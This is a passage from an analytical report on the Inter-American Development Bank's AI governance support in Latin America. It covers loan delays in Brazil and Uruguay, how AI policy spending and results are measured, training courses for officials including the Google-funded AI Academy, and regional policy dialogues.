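Brazilian loans can take a long time to start. The Board approved the Piauí loan on September 26, 2025, but Brazil's Senate must also authorize foreign borrowing by a state. The request reached the Senate in June 2026, and its economic affairs committee backed the loan on July 7, according to the Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 29, de 2026* (2026). The bank posted the Portuguese loan contract on September 1, more than eleven months after approval. It has since added two procurement plans to its page for the *Program for the Digital Transformation of the Government of the State*, the second in November. The AI certificate and the support for the secretariat have therefore had little time to produce results.

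PRODIGITAL and the Piauí loan both belong to Brazil Plus Digital, a $1 billion credit line from 2021. When Lafuente and colleagues proposed PRODIGITAL, they reported that the bank had allocated 83 percent of the line, including PRODIGITAL itself and a project still in preparation. The Board had already approved eight other loans, worth about $608 million. Four of them, which made up well over half of that amount, still had no signed contract. The payment rates listed for the other four imply that the bank had paid out roughly $76 million, or an eighth of the $608 million.

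BNDES waited even longer for an earlier IDB loan. The IDB's Board approved $150 million for a public security program in 2021, and the contract was still unsigned when the IDB proposed PRODIGITAL. Learning from this delay, the IDB started looking for city borrowers before BNDES signed the new loan.

### Does the groundwork count?

A defender of these loans could answer that AI policy depends on basic digital systems. An agency can't check an algorithm for bias if its records are on paper, and privacy rules do little good if the database isn't secure. Uruguay ranked first in Latin America and the Caribbean in a 2022 United Nations survey of digital government, yet Pareja Glass and colleagues found large gaps even there. Of 280 national agencies, 190 used some kind of electronic file system, and only 130 of those could exchange files with other agencies. Only about a third of the population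 had at least two of the seven main types of information in their electronic health summary, so a medical AI system trained on these records would miss a lot of information.

The argument is even stronger for a capable digital agency. The same proposal concludes that AGESIC needs the power to check directly whether other agencies follow its standards. A government would need a similar power to enforce rules on AI. AGESIC also had the contacts to bring courts, companies and legislators together for the AI strategy. It had built its position over more than 15 years of IDB support.

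Many Brazilian municipalities lack the digital groundwork for AI. Lafuente and colleagues report that only 14.6 percent have a digital government strategy and 35 percent have no electronic records system. A separate AI policy is probably not the best use of a small city's money.

Better data and stronger security also make AI easier to deploy, whether or not anyone is ready to supervise it. In 2023 the bank approved a fiscal loan to Uruguay that included AI for the tax authority, while AGESIC was still updating the national strategy. The older strategy gave the tax authority some principles to follow. But improving data and security doesn't guarantee that oversight will follow, and the 2024 loan has no target for oversight.

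The groundwork is a good reason to make digital government loans, but it doesn't justify counting them as spending on AI policy, because almost any computer system could qualify by the same reasoning. A fairer count would include only products that deal with AI by name, such as Uruguay's strategies or the support for Piauí's secretariat, and would separate spending on rules and oversight from purchases of AI tools.

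A small share doesn't prove neglect, however. Writing a strategy costs far less than building a data center, and a government with good staff might need only a few hundred thousand dollars to do it well. The size of the share matters less than whether the loan has an AI product with a deadline and someone responsible for it. Rocha could see that AGESIC was late because the 2019 loan had these, whereas the 2024 loan has only its six unnamed experiments.

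### What ratings and evaluations can show

The bank rates projects when they end, so it has not yet rated Uruguay's 2019 and 2024 loans, PRODIGITAL or the Piauí loan, which are all still in progress. The ratings may provide little information about AI. A loan with objectives for online services could earn a good rating without any AI work, or a bad one despite an excellent AI strategy.

For completion reports, the bank has a formula that measures how far a project has moved toward its target, which Rocha applies to the 2019 loan:

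(result − starting value) ÷ (target − starting value)

Uruguay's online transactions started at 0.8 million a year and should reach 3.3 million by the end of the program. They reached 1.61 million in 2023, roughly a third of the planned increase, which gives a score of about 0.3.

The formula does not show whether the 2019 loan caused the change. Uruguayans made about 832,000 online transactions in 2018 and 1,446,000 in 2021. That rise was almost 80 percent of the increase up to 2023, yet the program had spent only $139,000 by the end of 2021. The pandemic and an earlier IDB loan for putting transactions online are more likely causes, but someone who simply compared 2018 with 2023 would attribute the whole increase to the 2019 loan.

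Rocha's estimate of the savings has the same weakness. It values the time and transport saved by each online transaction at $7.96, for a total of $12.8 million in 2023. The same method gives $6.6 million for 2018, the year before the Board approved the loan, and $11.5 million for 2021.

The 2024 loan will use this before-and-after method for all the indicators tied to its specific objectives. The bank's review of the proposal also noted that the targets "require justification." AGESIC plans to spread 15 digital transformation projects at government agencies over three years, so it could run a better test by comparing agencies that take part in the first year with similar ones still waiting for their turn. To learn anything about AI policy, it would also need an indicator the loan lacks, such as the number of agencies that test their algorithms before using them.

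## Courses for officials and exchanges between governments

The IDB also trains officials, but only some of its courses concern AI policy. These teach officials to write AI rules, check a system for bias or decide whether a ministry should buy it. Other courses teach people to use AI tools at work, for example to summarize a report with a chatbot. A third group covers general digital skills, such as running a data center or using an online service.

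Training is uneven outside the region too. The OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government* reports that 32 of 36 countries have training programs to support AI in government, but only 13 train officials to use AI in policymaking.

| Program | Main kind of training | People |
|---|---|---|
| Management course under the regional grant RG-T4762 | Making AI policy | 52 planned |
| fAIr LAC course on responsible AI | Making AI policy | No figure on the course page |
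| Generative AI course for civil servants | Using AI tools | 3,586 registered and 454 finished by November 2024 |
| AI Academy with Apolitical | Mostly using AI tools | No figure in the launch announcement |
| El Salvador data infrastructure loan | General digital skills | About 2,000 women and 40,000 citizens planned |
| Belize public employment loan | General digital skills | 16,000 public employees expected to benefit |

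### Courses on AI policy

The management course has two places for each of the 26 borrowing members. The Inter-American Development Bank says it covers AI policies and strategies, data governance and the management of high-performance computing. Its stated purpose is to help policymakers promote the conditions AI needs, so it may focus more on growth than on oversight.

The course shares a $300,000 budget with two regional dialogues, so it can spend at most about $5,800 per person, enough for several days of teaching in person. The bank sees poor attendance as the grant's main risk, because senior officials from 26 countries have to attend. It plans to involve them early and confirm dates and travel well in advance. The target counts participants, so the bank could meet it without testing what anyone learned. With two people trained per country, a government could lose half of its trained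 staff if one person resigned.

Part of the $100,000 training budget in the Korean-funded grant RG-T4439 will pay for courses designed for the agencies responsible for AI policy, on subjects such as ethics and recent technical advances. The budget will also cover teaching materials and help with AI curricula and teacher training, but the Inter-American Development Bank doesn't say how it will divide the money.

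fAIr LAC had an online course on AI policy before either grant. The IDB's *¿Cómo hacer uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial?* ("How to use artificial intelligence responsibly?") is free, and an organization called C Minds helped to write it. It takes officials through the risks of an AI system from first idea to monitoring. They also study legal frameworks and ways of holding agencies to account, and practice applying ethical recommendations to real projects. Of the online courses, this one comes closest to teaching oversight.

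### Courses on using AI

Many public servants already use AI without training, which is a good reason to teach them. *How are governments using AI?*, a World Bank survey of governments in 60 economies published in September 2026, found that 44 percent of governments' internal AI use consists of individuals using it for ad hoc tasks, such as searching for information. Even in upper-middle- and high-income economies, about a third of governments describe their internal use as ad hoc.

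The World Bank warns of "shadow AI", or unauthorized use, as staff get access to tools faster than governments write guidance, though ad hoc use isn't always unauthorized. It lists skills, data quality, privacy and old computer systems among the persistent barriers. In low-income economies, which include few if any of the IDB's borrowers, 58 percent of governments cited a lack of AI policies and guidelines.

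A course on using chatbots can't supply the rules a ministry is missing. It could even increase unofficial use, if officials return more confident but still have no policy to follow. The World Bank notes that when officials use AI individually, the benefits may stay with them, whereas a government that builds AI into its formal procedures can monitor how well the AI works.

The IDB's own course on generative AI covers the technology's uses, limits and risks, and people who complete it receive a digital badge. A 2025 edition took seven hours, according to the IDB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, and the bank later offered a five-hour version as an open resource.

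Only about 13 percent of the people registered for the first edition of the course had finished it when Porrúa (2024) presented the figures to the region's digital government ministers in *Información, Conocimiento, Capacitación*. The course stayed open until December 20, so the final completion rate was probably higher.

In April 2026 Google announced that the IDB was launching the AI Academy with Apolitical, which runs an online learning platform for public servants. In *Partnering with Latin American governments on 3 new AI initiatives*, Google promises free training in Spanish, Portuguese, English and other languages. The Academy is part of the IDB's *ImplementaLAC*, an online hub that also teaches officials how to carry out policies and improve regulation. The hub's page gives no enrollment or completion figures.

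The Academy takes content from Apolitical's Government AI Campus. *The Government AI Campus in Action* (Apolitical, 2025) describes four courses: an introduction to AI, a course on its fundamentals, one for leaders and one on healthcare. Officials could learn something about policy, because the fundamentals course includes regulation and Apolitical planned a course on procurement. Demand seems stronger for practical skills, since an online event on using AI tools in government work drew 2,757 registrations, while one on lessons in AI regulation from around the world drew 845.

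It is unclear how much the Academy adds. The Campus was already free in Spanish and Portuguese in 2025, and Brazil's national school of public administration was adapting its courses for the government's own learning platform. The IDB may bring in some officials who would never have found the Campus, but others would have taken the same courses anyway.

In May 2026, Apolitical announced that the Campus had trained 500,000 public servants worldwide, but it gave no figure for the IDB's Academy. Nearly 200,000 of the total were in Rwanda, where the government made the introductory course mandatory, and another 100,000 were in India (Apolitical, 2026). An earlier total of 100,000 included everyone who visited the site to use Campus tools and content, while about 62,000 had enrolled in a course.

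### Google's role in the Academy

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave Apolitical $5 million for the Campus. The grant pays for five new courses, translation into ten languages, and country-specific case studies. The Rockefeller Foundation also supports the Campus. The IDB describes the AI part of ImplementaLAC as "Powered by Google and Apolitical", and Biometric Update's *Google investing $5M into LatAm DPI projects through Co-Develop* described the training as one Google itself plans to offer.

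Google pays for the training and also sells AI to governments. In the post announcing the Academy, it named Brazil's federal tax authority and Mexico's federal audit office as users of its AI. It also advised governments to expand cloud capacity and to write rules that manage specific risks "without hindering local innovation." Those rules may cover the products Google sells.

A course could serve Google's interests without praising the company, simply by leaving out when a ministry should refuse to buy AI or how to get out of a cloud contract. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that public services may become private "black boxes" as governments turn to outside AI providers. In the bank's own model policy, Martorell and Porrúa write that using closed models run by foreign companies puts a government's control over its data directly at risk. They want governments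 to consider open models that they can audit and host themselves.

The case for the partnership is that it gives officials courses their governments might not pay for. Doron Avni, a Google vice president for government affairs and public policy, argued in a release by Apolitical (2025) that everyone needs access to training to realize AI's benefits. In Google's *Apolitical building skilled governments*, Apolitical's chief executive, Robyn Scott, cited a survey of more than 4,000 public servants, which found that only 35 percent of those rolling out AI knew of frameworks for using it safely.

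Apolitical's course descriptions don't promote Google's products, and outside academics helped design or review several of the courses. The concern is therefore a conflict of interest rather than proven bias. The IDB could reduce this concern by adding its own lessons on choosing and rejecting suppliers, based on the model policy it has published.

### The San José meetings

Officials can also learn from each other. Costa Rica and the IDB hosted the first regional dialogue on AI policy in San José on December 4 and 5, 2025. The IDB says officials from more than 20 countries attended, along with academics, business leaders and international organizations. Speakers included Chile's digital government director, El Salvador's innovation secretary and the head of Panama's digital agency.

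Much of the program was talks and panels on subjects such as health, justice and public security. One session was for country delegations only. They split into groups for the Southern Cone, the Andean region, the Caribbean, and Central America with Mexico and the Dominican Republic, and discussed topics the countries had chosen beforehand from a list.

The meeting was supposed to advance a common roadmap for responsible AI in government. The IDB's event page, *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean*, has a summary video, slides and interviews, but no roadmap or list of government commitments. Governments may have agreed on priorities in private, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has acted on them.

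Costa Rica, the OECD and the IDB also held a workshop for the OECD's AI policy toolkit, which will give governments guidance on designing and carrying out AI policies. Costa Rica started the toolkit project as chair of the OECD's 2025 ministerial meeting. The workshop was the second in a series, and the organizers planned more in Africa and the Middle East.

Participants first heard about the OECD's AI principles and the IDB's AI Framework, then discussed in groups what makes trustworthy AI difficult to achieve in the region. Later they shared practices that had worked and commented on features of the toolkit's online platform. Three countries, one each from Central America, the Caribbean and South America, presented the sectors they wanted to prioritize. The workshop let governments suggest changes to the toolkit before the OECD finished it, but the event page doesn't show which of their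 comments the OECD used.

After the dialogue, the IDB shared publications with participants, including a study of AI regulation in the region and another that maps 83 public registers and similar repositories of government algorithms. Martorell and Porrúa, who both spoke at the dialogue, published their model policy in 2026. Costa Rica's new IDB grant supports the toolkit's design and use. The bank promised a second dialogue in 2026, but the event page lists no date.

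UNESCO and CAF support a separate series of meetings. At one in June 2026, ministers and other senior officials adopted the Santo Domingo Declaration, which approves a roadmap for 2026 and 2027, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of AI policies. The roadmap's subjects include regulation, talent, vulnerable groups and infrastructure. Earlier summits in Santiago and Montevideo had set up a working group and a first roadmap. The declaration doesn't prove that any government changed its rules, but outsiders can check what governments do against it. A separate IDB roadmap would partly duplicate the one governments have already approved.

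### Training inside larger loans

Digital loans can train many more people than these courses and meetings, but mostly in subjects other than AI policy. For example, the IDB approved a $60 million loan to El Salvador. Its first component equips a state data center and moves digital services to it, and its second trains infrastructure specialists, technology staff and citizens. The two main training targets cover 42,000 women and other citizens, about 95 percent of whom will learn basic digital skills. The bank doesn't mention AI in its announcement of the loan.

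In Belize, an $8 million loan and $1 million from the government will pay for a new personnel system, payroll controls, cybersecurity and training. The IDB expects about 16,000 public employees to benefit. That figure includes both people who attend a course and people whose office gets a better payroll system, so it isn't a count of trained staff. The announcement doesn't mention AI.

Such training may be useful groundwork, but if the bank counted all trainees together, the 52 people on the AI policy course would barely affect the total, even though they are the most likely to write AI rules.

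IDB Lab expects its GovTech Connect program to train more than 1,200 officials in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay and to develop at least 100 technology solutions for government. Some of those officials may learn to oversee AI, but the target doesn't include a separate figure for them.

### Evidence that training works

Completion is the easiest result to measure, though rates vary widely with the kind of course. The United Arab Emirates government made an Apolitical course mandatory, and 50.5 percent of enrollees finished it within two months. Coursera, a company that hosts IDB courses, reports a 73 percent completion rate and 41,350 enrollments for its work with the bank in 2025. Those figures come from a page promoting Coursera's services and cover all subjects, including project management and creative entrepreneurship, so they do not show enrollment or completion for the bank's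 AI courses specifically.

Testing officials' knowledge before and after a course would be more useful. A badge shows that someone met the course's requirements, but not how much they already knew. Neither the IDB nor Apolitical gives before-and-after test scores in its accounts of these courses. For AI policy, the bank could give officials a flawed contract for an AI system before and after the course and count how many flaws they find each time.

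Evidence that participants use the training at work comes mostly from their own reports. Apolitical reports that 84 percent of more than 10,000 responses agreed that the Campus had made people more effective at work. But people who liked a course may be more likely to answer, and those who feel more effective may not make better decisions. Apolitical's individual stories are even weaker evidence. In one from Kenya, a trainer who had taken a Campus course says at least half of the public servants he taught changed their perspective on AI, but the accompanying text gives the share as 40 percent.

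Coursera quotes a participant in the IDB's digital government course who redesigned a public agency's document system and cut file retrieval time by 40 percent. This result is more concrete, and the bank could verify it by asking the agency for its records, but it concerns general digital skills.

None of these accounts links a course to a new AI rule, a rejected purchase or a corrected system. The clearest change in practice connected to IDB support was at Chile's medical leave agency, and it came from contract terms that officials had to apply rather than from a course. The bank could get better evidence by contacting the management course's 52 participants a year later and asking what their ministries had changed.
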